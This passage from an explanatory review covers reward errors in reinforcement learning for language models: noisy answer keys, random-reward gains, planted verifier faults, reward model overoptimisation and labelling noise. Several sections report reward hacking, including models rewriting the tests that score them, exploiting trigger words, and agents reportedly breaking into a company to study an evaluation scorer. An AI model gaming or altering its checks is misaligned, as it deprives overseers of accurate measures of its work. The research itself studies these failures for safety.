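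The most harmful wrong answer keys should therefore be those that match the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang (2026) tested such keys in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier studies had claimed that models could learn nearly as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang found that the supposedly wrong data contained correct answers. Gupta and Joshi put the share of correct answers at 16.4 percent and attribute it to incomplete answer keys and to checks that missed equivalent forms.

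When Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers and trained on wrong ones, results on mathematics benchmarks were 8 to 10 percent worse than with clean training. Gupta and Joshi found that the average loss grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answer keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. The forward correction of Cai and colleagues did not help, even with the true error rates, and rechecking the keys was the only remedy that worked. Zhu and Kang also found that real annotation errors reduced accuracy by 5 to 12 percent when the task was writing database queries.

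A loss of 9.8 points is small for a key with no right answers, compared with the collapse of Rad and colleagues' model at J = −0.1. This is probably because the benchmarks contain new questions. A wrong key rewards one particular wrong answer to each question, and learning to write 12 for one problem teaches the model little about how to fail at another. In the programming experiment, wrong programs of every kind earned more reward than right ones, so the model could learn to be wrong in general.

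### Leaky tests and rejected formats

Unit tests that omit a case make a similar persistent error. Gupta and Joshi report that the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3 percent of an untrained model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong.

They also describe an experiment that compared training on the original tests with training on the larger set. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 points. Over 800 steps, the share of reward that went to false positives did not grow.

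A possible explanation is that, under GRPO, a faulty program that passes because the tests omit some cases earns the same reward as a correct one, never more. A model that can already solve the problem therefore has no incentive to write faulty programs. The omitted cases also differ from problem to problem, so the model would have to find a separate fault for each. A more capable model, or one trained for longer, could still do so, because the tests do not prevent it.

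False negatives that depend on format are different because the model can learn to avoid them. If a checker accepts only answers inside a box, correct boxed answers earn more reward than correct unboxed ones, and the model learns to add the box. This can waste training time but needn't make the answers worse. When the model does not find an accepted format, it loses useful feedback. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which a model trained with a rule-based checker scored 51.82, and correcting the checker's false rejections raised the score to 54.46.

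### The dispute over gains from random rewards

A reward assigned by coin toss has a J of 0 and contains no information about the answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless found that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The first version of the paper also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 from rewarding only the format.

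The gains must come from the model and the algorithm, since the rewards contain nothing to learn. Shao and colleagues attribute them to clipping, which stops GRPO from rewarding changes in a word's probability beyond a set limit. If the limit is 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.9 can reach the lower bound of 0.72 but not the upper bound of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards push its probability up and down equally often, but clipping restrains only the downward pushes, so words that were already likely tend to become more likely.

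One such habit in this model was to reason by writing code without running it. Training with spurious rewards raised its frequency from 65 percent to over 90 percent. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from the same rewards, which fits the idea that training amplified a habit particular to Qwen.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that the Qwen model had already been trained on the test questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But the paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it assumes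 part of what it tries to explain.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. According to Gupta and Joshi, it argues that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal, and that strong models from other families also improve with random rewards. The paper itself says that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. It also argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, but Qwen may still have seen the test questions.

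Some of the gain may also come from how the models were measured. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and official or standardised results for the same models. If a poor prompt lowers a model's starting score, training can appear to improve its reasoning when it only teaches the model how to present an answer. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model has a few worked examples in its prompt.

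These explanations are partly compatible, since clipping could cause the model to produce memorised answers. The studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Random rewards don't help in general. They added only 0.6 points in the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues and ruined training in the experiment by Lv and colleagues.

The dispute affects how to interpret the experiments on noise, because a model that improves under noisy rewards may do so for reasons that have little to do with whether the rewards are correct. Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking the answers. The model reached 70.21 percent on MATH-500 before its score declined. By this comparison, checking the answers added only 5.6 points to the peak score, and flipping 40 percent of the rewards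 removed 3.8 of those points.

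## Reward errors that a policy can learn to trigger or create

A flaw in how the verifier reads answers can do much more damage than a wrong answer key, because the policy writes the answers but can't make the question with the wrong key come up more often. Several groups of researchers have deliberately built such flaws into verifiers to find out which ones a model learns to exploit and how much true reward it then loses.

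### Planted faults in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of long decimal numbers such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can calculate the right answer, so the researchers had a perfect verifier and could add one fault at a time. They trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps of 256 answers each, with new questions at every step. They also scored every answer with the perfect verifier, without using those scores in training, to track the true reward and the false positive rate throughout.

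The table gives the percentage of right answers on 500 new questions.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers written in a common formula notation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
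| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, as in earlier experiments, although OLMo still finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The systematic false negatives also only delayed learning. The models stopped using the notation that the verifier rejected, then learned normally.

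This was true even in an extreme case, where the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all right answers. Qwen then switched to Chinese, while OLMo found a way of writing English that the language detector misclassified, and both went on to learn arithmetic. Models can't always find a way to get right answers accepted. If a verifier rejects every answer to a category of questions, the model has no accepted answer to learn from, and its accuracy on those questions can't improve.

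When near misses were accepted, the false positive rate was nearly 1 by about step 50, meaning almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass. Answers to the same question then rarely differed in reward, so training stalled while the models were still making small mistakes.

The researchers then halved the range of accepted errors, so that the verifier accepted answers that were too high but not too low, or the reverse. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse models, especially with OLMo. A likely reason is that a model aiming at the exact answer will sometimes fall on the rejected side. If the right answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 100 to 110, the safest target is 105.

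The models learned a whole style of answering along with each trigger word. Those trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly. Those trained with "python" learned to write computer code for the sum and then make up its output, because they could not run it. The correct answer to the sum above is 79.637, but one of these models gave −33.054.

The plateaus may also reflect less learning than they appear to. The untrained Qwen model was right 20.6 percent of the time with ordinary sampling, but 53.3 percent of the time when the researchers made it favour its most likely words more strongly. Training tends to have a similar effect, so part of the rise to 64.3 percent with "Certainly" may not reflect any new skill.

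### Conditional advantage and trigger frequency

To explain why one word caused a plateau and the other a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

Here A*(y) is the advantage that answer y would get from the perfect verifier. If half the answers to every question are right, a right answer has a true advantage of 1 and a wrong one has −1. If 60 percent of the answers containing a phrase are right, the phrase's conditional advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If only 40 percent are right, it is −0.2.

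A positive value means that the phrase tends to accompany good answers, so rewarding it does not work directly against the task. The value depends on the phrase, the model and the questions. Writing code without running it ruined the arithmetic here, but it may have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the experiments with random rewards, where the model's score rose as it wrote more code.

The researchers tested the idea on OLMo with three-word phrases. They sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained model and found 149 suitable phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of them. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

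| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 percent | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 percent | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 percent | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 percent | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage caused a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first, because they spread along with the right answers. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. But "let me verify" disappeared as the model learned to give right answers without it, and the fault did almost no harm.

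The error rate at the start of training would not have predicted these results. Before training, OLMo was right about 16 percent of the time and "reason step by" appeared in 12.8 percent of its answers, so the phrase can't have appeared in more than about 15 percent of the wrong ones. The verifier accepted every right answer, so J was at least about 0.85. OLMo reached 87.4 percent with a verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random, even though that verifier has a J of only 0.5. J predicts the direction of learning only while the error rates stay constant, and here training raised the false positive rate.

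Calculating the conditional advantage requires a perfect verifier for at least a sample of answers, and the designer has to know which triggers to look for. The evidence comes from one task. The main results were similar in repeated runs, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter model, but they changed with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. Accepting near misses made this model collapse at most tolerances. The researchers suggest that it could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding near misses provided little incentive to improve.

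### How the share of accepted errors grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training makes such errors more common. They assume a verifier that never rejects a right answer but accepts some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Every answer is then right, a hack, or rejected. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, which is also the average observed reward, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The model's accuracy is

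accuracy = p × (1 − q)

The paper describes training as a smooth, exact climb towards higher observed reward. Along this path p never falls, but q can move either way. Proposition 3.1 states that accuracy falls while the observed reward rises if, at some moment,

p × growth rate of q > (1 − q) × growth rate of p

The left side is the accuracy lost because a larger share of the accepted answers are hacks. The right side is the accuracy gained because the verifier accepts more answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 50 percent of answers and 40 percent of those are hacks, so accuracy is 30 percent. If acceptance rises to 60 percent and the share of hacks to 45 percent, accuracy rises to 33 percent. If the share of hacks instead rises to 55 percent, accuracy falls to 27 percent, although the observed reward is the same in both cases.

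Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for q to grow. For each of the three groups of answers, there is a vector that describes how to change the model's parameters to make that group more likely as quickly as possible. (It is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability.) Call these vectors g for right answers, h for hacks and n for rejected answers. The share of hacks grows if and only if

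(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

The first term, the correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over right answers, and negative if they favour right answers over hacks. The second term, the hack bias, can't be negative. It is proportional to q because training reinforces hacks in proportion to their share of the accepted answers.

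For example, suppose that in a coding task the rejected programs ignore the sample cases in the question, the correct programs take them into account, and the hacks work only on those cases. Learning to pay attention to the sample cases moves the model from rejected programs towards correct ones, but it can also move the model further, to the hacks, in which case the leakage is positive.

### A worked case

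For example, a single question might have only three possible answers, one of each kind. The model has one adjustable number per answer, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Then |h − g|² is always 2 and the leakage is always −1, so the condition becomes 2q > 1. The hack becomes more likely relative to the right answer if it is the more common of the two, and less likely if it is the rarer.

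Suppose the model starts out giving the right answer 10 percent of the time and the hack 20 percent of the time. Following the equations of the smooth climb gives these stages:

| | Right answer | Hack | Rejected answer | Observed reward | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 percent | 20 percent | 70 percent | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy at its peak | 17 percent | 58 percent | 25 percent | 0.75 | 0.77 |
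| Later | 13 percent | 80 percent | 7 percent | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Later still | 8 percent | 90 percent | 2 percent | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Accuracy improves at first because both accepted answers, the right one and the hack, gain probability as the rejected answer loses it. Once the rejected answer has little probability left, the hack can gain much more only if the right answer loses some. If training continues, the right answer's probability falls towards zero. For a single question, dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the average speed of this process but not its path.

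If the model instead starts with the right answer at 20 percent and the hack at 10 percent, the first two columns swap and the right answer wins. The verifier gives both answers a reward of 1 in either case, so the initial frequencies alone decide the outcome. This is probably part of why "reason step by" ruined the model and the rarer "let me verify" did not.

In a neural network, the same parameters affect many answers, so the leakage can be positive and even a rare hack can spread. The condition also applies only to the model at one moment. All three vectors change during training, so growth at one point doesn't guarantee growth later.

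Moya and colleagues compared the theory with simulations. Accuracy rose when hacks made up 10 percent of the accepted answers at the start, rose and then fell when they made up 30 percent, and fell throughout when they made up 50 percent. They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question came with a hint in which only those two digits were correct.

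Before reinforcement learning, the model was fine-tuned on a mixture of 30 percent right answers, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2 percent were right. The fine-tuning data contained as many right answers as hacks and the verifier rewarded both equally, so the model probably came to favor hacks because copying a hint is easier to learn than applying the rules. The paper also proves that nothing in the verifier's record distinguishes accepted hacks from right answers.

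### Verifiers that overrate answers

The faults in these experiments were artificial, but ordinary design choices can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which the model has to find a general rule that explains some labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the examples get the right labels. Models trained with this checker learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one did so on up to 74 percent of the hard puzzles. Observed and true reward began to diverge after about 250 steps.

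*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared several flawed verifiers on one task. A model with 4 billion parameters was given a request that a computer system's access rules had allowed or blocked, and had to explain the decision by naming which of the request's ten features determined it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true reward is high if the explanation names all of those features and no others.

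One of the verifiers checked only whether the named features were sufficient to determine the decision, so an explanation that named every feature always passed. In two training runs, the average number of features named started between 5 and 6 and rose to 7.5 in one run and 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the verifier's score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained with the exact reward improved to 0.838 and 0.905.

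A verifier that checked only for missing features led to the same padding. Another checked only whether the model stated the right decision, and soon accepted everything. In 137 of 150 steps it gave every answer in a group the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from those steps.

Random errors also did serious damage in this experiment. When the verifier made random errors in 30 percent of its checks for whether an explanation named a feature, the true reward fell to 0.641, about as low as with the exploited verifier. Even a 15 percent error rate affects about 80 percent of explanations, because each explanation involves ten features. The random errors made the observed reward lower than the model deserved, whereas the exploited verifier gave explanations near-perfect scores.

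Arunkumar and colleagues tried to predict the damage before training. They measured each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They then fitted the formula

loss of true reward ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

In the first set of runs, β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them, so the same selection error did 2.3 times as much harm with an overrating verifier. The proposed reason is that overrating rewards bad behavior that the model can learn, while underrating mostly discards good examples.

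The effect sizes changed when the researchers repeated the work with different software and models. The verifier that checked for sufficiency reduced the true reward in all ten new runs, but by 0.017 to 0.096 instead of about 0.22, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The ratio between overrating and underrating verifiers was 3.2 (uncertainty range 1.0 to 10.5). A weak starting model lost hardly any true reward, while a better-trained version lost 0.087, which suggests that a model needs some competence before it can exploit the error.

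These results are more hopeful than those of Egashira and colleagues, who doubted that measurements taken before training could predict the outcome. But the designers deliberately included padded explanations in the test, so the selection error reflected a weakness they already had in mind and would not have revealed a trigger that nobody thought to test.

### Agents that alter the evaluator

An agent that can act on the system that scores it can create errors that weren't there before, whereas a classifier can't change the labels in its training set. Someone else can change those labels, as in data poisoning, but the classifier plays no part in it.

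Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied this with two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which learned to solve programming problems of medium and high difficulty. The researchers deliberately gave them permission to change the tests that scored their programs, but never asked them to do so. Both models went through three phases, in each of five repeated runs:

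- For about ten steps, the models often altered the tests but gained little, because the altered tests still made demands that their own programs couldn't meet.
- They then largely gave this up and tried to solve the problems, mostly without success.
- After about step 25, they returned to altering the tests, now in a way that let any program pass, and this soon dominated.

Gupta and Joshi report that Phi-4-mini ended up altering the tests 99.9 percent of the time. When it could not alter them, it solved 1.2 percent of the problems on the first attempt.

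Ordinary reinforcement can explain the return in the third phase without assuming that the models planned it. Failed alterations received no reward, so training made them rarer. A few alterations of a kind that worked would then have received a high reward and become more common. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in between also helped the models learn what a passing result looks like, but they did not test this separately.

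The researchers also examined whether the models returned to altering the tests when they earned too little reward for correct solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never returned to altering the tests, while Llama, which still solved fewer problems, did. In a separate experiment, the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to altering the tests.

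GRPO helps to explain this, because it gives a success a larger advantage when successes are rare in the group. An alteration that passes while the rest of the group fails gets a large advantage, but it gets none if the other answers are correct programs that also pass. Training therefore reinforces exploiting the same fault much more strongly on problems that the model can't solve.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines where the behaviour comes from. Its task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could also alter the problem or the test, and a separate check, which it could not affect, recorded whether it had solved the original problem. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the game.

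The researchers then added a common preliminary step, fine-tuning the smaller models to imitate solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. They collected about 16,000 solutions and kept the ones that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of those they kept were cheats, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The fine-tuned models hardly ever cheated at first, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat on most problems. Both cheated more than 96 percent of the time in the final evaluation.

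This experiment combines the two kinds of faulty evaluator. In the supervised stage, the bad examples worked like label noise and did little visible harm, roughly in proportion to their share of the data. Reinforcement learning then made the same behaviour about 80 times as common as it had been in the examples. In terms of the visit-ratio bound, the policy shifted toward the cases where the reward was wrong, while the size of the error in those cases stayed the same.

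The examples also influenced how the models cheated. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always changed the problem. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always changed the test, as in the examples. Khalifa and colleagues found that some of the cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems.

Llama-3.1-8B, however, almost never cheated, even after fine-tuning on the same examples. In another test with 2,000 examples, smaller models learned to cheat sooner when 10 or 20 percent of the examples were cheats than when 5 percent were. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. But because the total was fixed at 2,000, the number of cheats rose with their share, from 100 to 400, so the test doesn't show which of the two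 mattered.

In both studies, an alteration affected only the score of the answer that contained it. Theorists can therefore treat it as one more kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts. A lasting alteration would also change the scores of later answers, the case that Everitt and colleagues left open in 2017.

### Do agents seek out errors?

Whether these models searched for faults in their evaluators depends on how they chose their actions.

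A planning agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so it can head for an error it has never experienced. If the house robot read in a manual what the shower does to its sensor, it could go to the shower on its first day. Ring and Orseau's agent likewise uses the delusion box once it assigns a high enough probability to the box existing.

GRPO and similar methods, by contrast, make an answer more likely only after the model has written it, or something like it, and received a reward. In the experiments on decimal sums, each model wrote 128,000 answers during training. A phrase that appears once in 10,000 answers would have appeared about 13 times, but one that appears once in a million would have had only a 12 percent chance of appearing at all.

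Turner (2022), in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued from this difference that people often misunderstand what reward does. In his account, a reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded action, and the trained agent need not have a concept of reward or want it. Someone who knows that a drug would be intensely rewarding can still decide not to try it, and then the drug never shapes their habits. Similarly, an agent that never presses its own reward button never learns to press it.

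Several results support this account for current training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" while learning arithmetic, so the fault that had ruined the other models did not affect it. Faults that depend on an answer's length being within a narrow range also did little harm in most cases, because the models rarely learned to write answers of the right length. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with eight biases planted in AI judges. The trained models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

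A policy may also fail to learn to exploit a trigger that works only some of the time. When "python" made the verifier accept a wrong answer only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit the word at all and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Using the word would have earned more reward at the start, when the models' own accuracy was only about 20 percent. The models probably learned to solve the problems before use of the word could spread, and after that, correct answers earned rewards more reliably.

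One objection to Turner's argument is that language models have been trained on a great deal of text about tests, scores and cheating, so they may try an exploit long before chance alone would produce it. In Wu and Tang's experiment, a large share of the first answers tried to alter the tests, before any reward could have encouraged it. Reinforcement still had to select the version that worked, but the attempts came from earlier training. A model that reasons before it answers could also work out what a verifier will accept and use the result immediately, much as a planner would.

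Another objection is that a model rewarded for many different exploits might learn a general habit of doing whatever currently earns a reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested a model that had already learned three families of exploits. When the researchers blocked two of them without telling the model, it concentrated on the third. When they rewarded only genuine success, it largely stopped exploiting, but direct questioning could still bring out the ability. This is consistent with how quickly the behaviour returned when the old reward was restored.

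This shows that the model was not limited to one exploit, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because reinforcement alone would shift a model that still occasionally produces all three exploits towards whichever one is rewarded. A clearer test would be whether a model uses an exploit it never produced in training the first time that exploit becomes available.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a possible case of such planning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). According to METR, OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If so, they acted more like a planner interested in its reward than like a policy in which a rewarded phrase slowly spreads, but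 this does not show which part of their training caused the behaviour.

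## Reward models, AI judges and people as evaluators

A program can check a sum or run a test suite, but it can't check whether an essay is clear or advice is sound, so developers rely on people's judgement for such tasks. People are too slow to score every answer a model writes during training, so they usually compare a limited number of answers, and a reward model trained on their choices scores the rest. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

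RLHF involves both kinds of error. Fitting the reward model is supervised learning, so labellers' mistakes at that stage are label noise. Any errors the reward model learns from those mistakes become reward corruption once a policy is trained on the model's scores.

### From labels to policy

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that

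probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function. People choose evenly between two answers with the same score, and they choose an answer with a lead of 1 point 73 percent of the time. Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' recorded choices most likely.

Suppose the labellers slightly prefer longer answers, as if every extra 100 words were worth 0.2 points. When two answers are equally good but differ by 100 words, they choose the longer one 55 percent of the time. When one answer is better by 1 point, they choose it 77 percent of the time if it is 100 words longer and 69 percent if it is 100 words shorter. Averaged over both cases, they still choose the better answer 73 percent of the time, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the bias. More labels wouldn't remove it either, because the reward model would only learn the 0.2-point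 bonus more exactly.

The policy then trains on these scores, usually with a KL penalty of weight β. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, restate a known result about the best policy under this penalty, which amounts to

probability of an answer ∝ its initial probability × e^(r/β)

If the initial model writes the two equally good answers in the earlier example equally often, a policy trained with β = 1 writes the longer one 55 percent of the time, just as often as the labellers chose it. With the same labels and β = 0.1, the longer answer becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the shorter one, so the policy writes it 88 percent of the time.

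A policy can also write answers unlike any that the labellers saw. Suppose the labellers compared only answers of 100 to 300 words. In that range, the true reward rises by 0.5 points per 100 words because longer answers leave less out. Beyond 300 words, padding lowers the true reward by 0.1 points per 100 words. A reward model that fits a straight line to the comparisons adds 0.7 points per 100 words at every length.

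| Length of answer | True reward | Score that the labellers' choices would imply | Score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 300 words | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 600 words | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 words | 0.8 | 2.8 | 7.0 |

The labellers' bias is large enough to outweigh the loss of quality from padding, so the policy would write overlong answers even if people scored every one. The reward model adds a further error by extending a trend beyond its data. Even with perfect labels, it would learn 0.5 points per 100 words and give a 1,000-word answer 5.0 points instead of 0.8.

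### Overoptimisation with perfect labels

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models trained on labels that contained no mistakes. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they replaced human evaluators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons, then optimised a policy against each one using PPO or best-of-N sampling.

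As optimisation went on, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score continued to rise. Gao and his co-authors call this overoptimisation. They describe the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the initial model, a measure of how far the policy has moved:

best-of-N sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

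reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). With best-of-N sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers derived this formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it held in tests with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion. This unexpected result doesn't fit the prediction by Everitt and colleagues that more capable agents will exploit corrupt rewards better. But the experiment compared only two sizes of policy, and Gao and colleagues did not think either was capable enough to manipulate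 the reward model deliberately.

Random errors in the scores can't easily explain why the gold score fell. If the errors are independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed, choosing answers with higher scores still raises the expected true reward, but by less than it raises the score. For example, if the errors vary as much as the true rewards, an answer that scores 2 points higher is better by 1 point on average. A fall therefore requires errors with a different distribution or errors that depend on the answer. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the reward model failing on answers unlike its training data, and use length as an example. They also report that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

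Developers can limit this failure by collecting new labels for the policy's current answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds would add β × d × log k to the final gold score, if α and β stay the same from round to round. In the example with padded answers, new labels would lower the score for 1,000 words from 7.0 to 2.8, but not to 0.8, because the same labellers would still prefer longer answers. Gao and colleagues' experiment could not show this remaining error because its labels always agreed with its true reward.

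### Random mistakes in the labels

Human labels are far from perfect. Annotators who compare the same answers typically agree only 60 to 75 percent of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). Some disagreements are not mistakes, since people can reasonably differ about which answer is better.

If the mistakes are random and labels are plentiful, the reward model still ranks answers correctly, just as symmetric flips of class labels leave the ranking of classifiers intact. But the differences in score shrink. If each label flips with a probability of 25 percent, a 90 percent preference for answer A over answer B shrinks to 70 percent, and the difference in score falls from 2.2 points to 0.85. At this flip rate, the difference can't exceed 1.1 points, however much better A is. The policy therefore gains less reward by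 writing A instead of B, and a KL penalty of the same weight keeps it closer to the initial model.

Wang and colleagues derive a corrected loss that undoes this shrinkage. It depends on the flip rate, which is unknown in practice, so they treat it as a tunable setting. The corrected loss gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the reward model, because many of these labels are wrong if errors are random. If labellers are biased, this could make the reward model worse. For example, once a reward model has learned to favour length, the labels that contradict it most will include many where people rightly chose a short answer.

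When labels are limited, random labelling mistakes also cause errors in the reward model. Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with gold labels using open models and a training set of 46,000 prompts. They used perfect labels in one condition and mislabelled 25 percent of the comparisons in the other. They trained five reward models on the same labels, varying only the initial values of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean.

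Compared with a single reward model, these combinations raised the final gold score in best-of-N sampling by up to about 30 percent with perfect labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy labels. Taking the mean no longer prevented overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement still did, at least for up to 12,500 answers per question.

The five models also disagreed much more when the labels were noisy, although they were all trained on the same wrong labels. During PPO training on the mean score, their disagreement grew by a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that the policy was moving towards answers that some of the models scored too highly. With the disagreement penalty, disagreement grew by only about 20 percent.

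The mistakes in the labels may have been random, but a trained reward model repeats the same error every time it scores the same answer, so a policy can find the error and exploit it. Combining several reward models helps because their errors partly differ, but it would not remove a preference for long answers that they all learned from the same labels.

### Mistakes that depend on what people compare

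Labellers probably make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters with simulated robots that learned to walk or run. A program labelled pairs of movements by comparing their true rewards, and the researchers reversed 10 to 40 percent of the labels. They trained the robots with RIME, an algorithm that detects labels inconsistent with the reward model's predictions and filters them out or reverses them.

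The table gives the average final reward over five runs when 30 percent of the verdicts were wrong.

| Which verdicts were wrong | Walker (two legs) | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Mostly pairs with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Mostly pairs of similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs with nearly equal scores from the reward model | 498 | 182 | 195 |
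| Pairs that were similar and had nearly equal scores | 369 | 295 | 156 |

With the same number of wrong labels, every pattern of mistakes did more damage than random mistakes on HalfCheetah and Quadruped. On Walker, random mistakes did the most damage. The runs varied widely (the standard deviation for random mistakes on Quadruped was 194), so many individual differences are uncertain. When 10 percent of the labels were wrong, patterned mistakes led to a lower reward than random ones in 83 percent of the comparisons across the three robots.

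RIME's method of filtering out surprising verdicts helps explain the damage. When the reward model gives two movements nearly equal scores, neither verdict is surprising, so a wrong one passes the filter. Algorithms without such a filter often did better. Of the four algorithms tested, RIME was not the best in 94 percent of cases on HalfCheetah, 63 percent on Walker and 56 percent on Quadruped.

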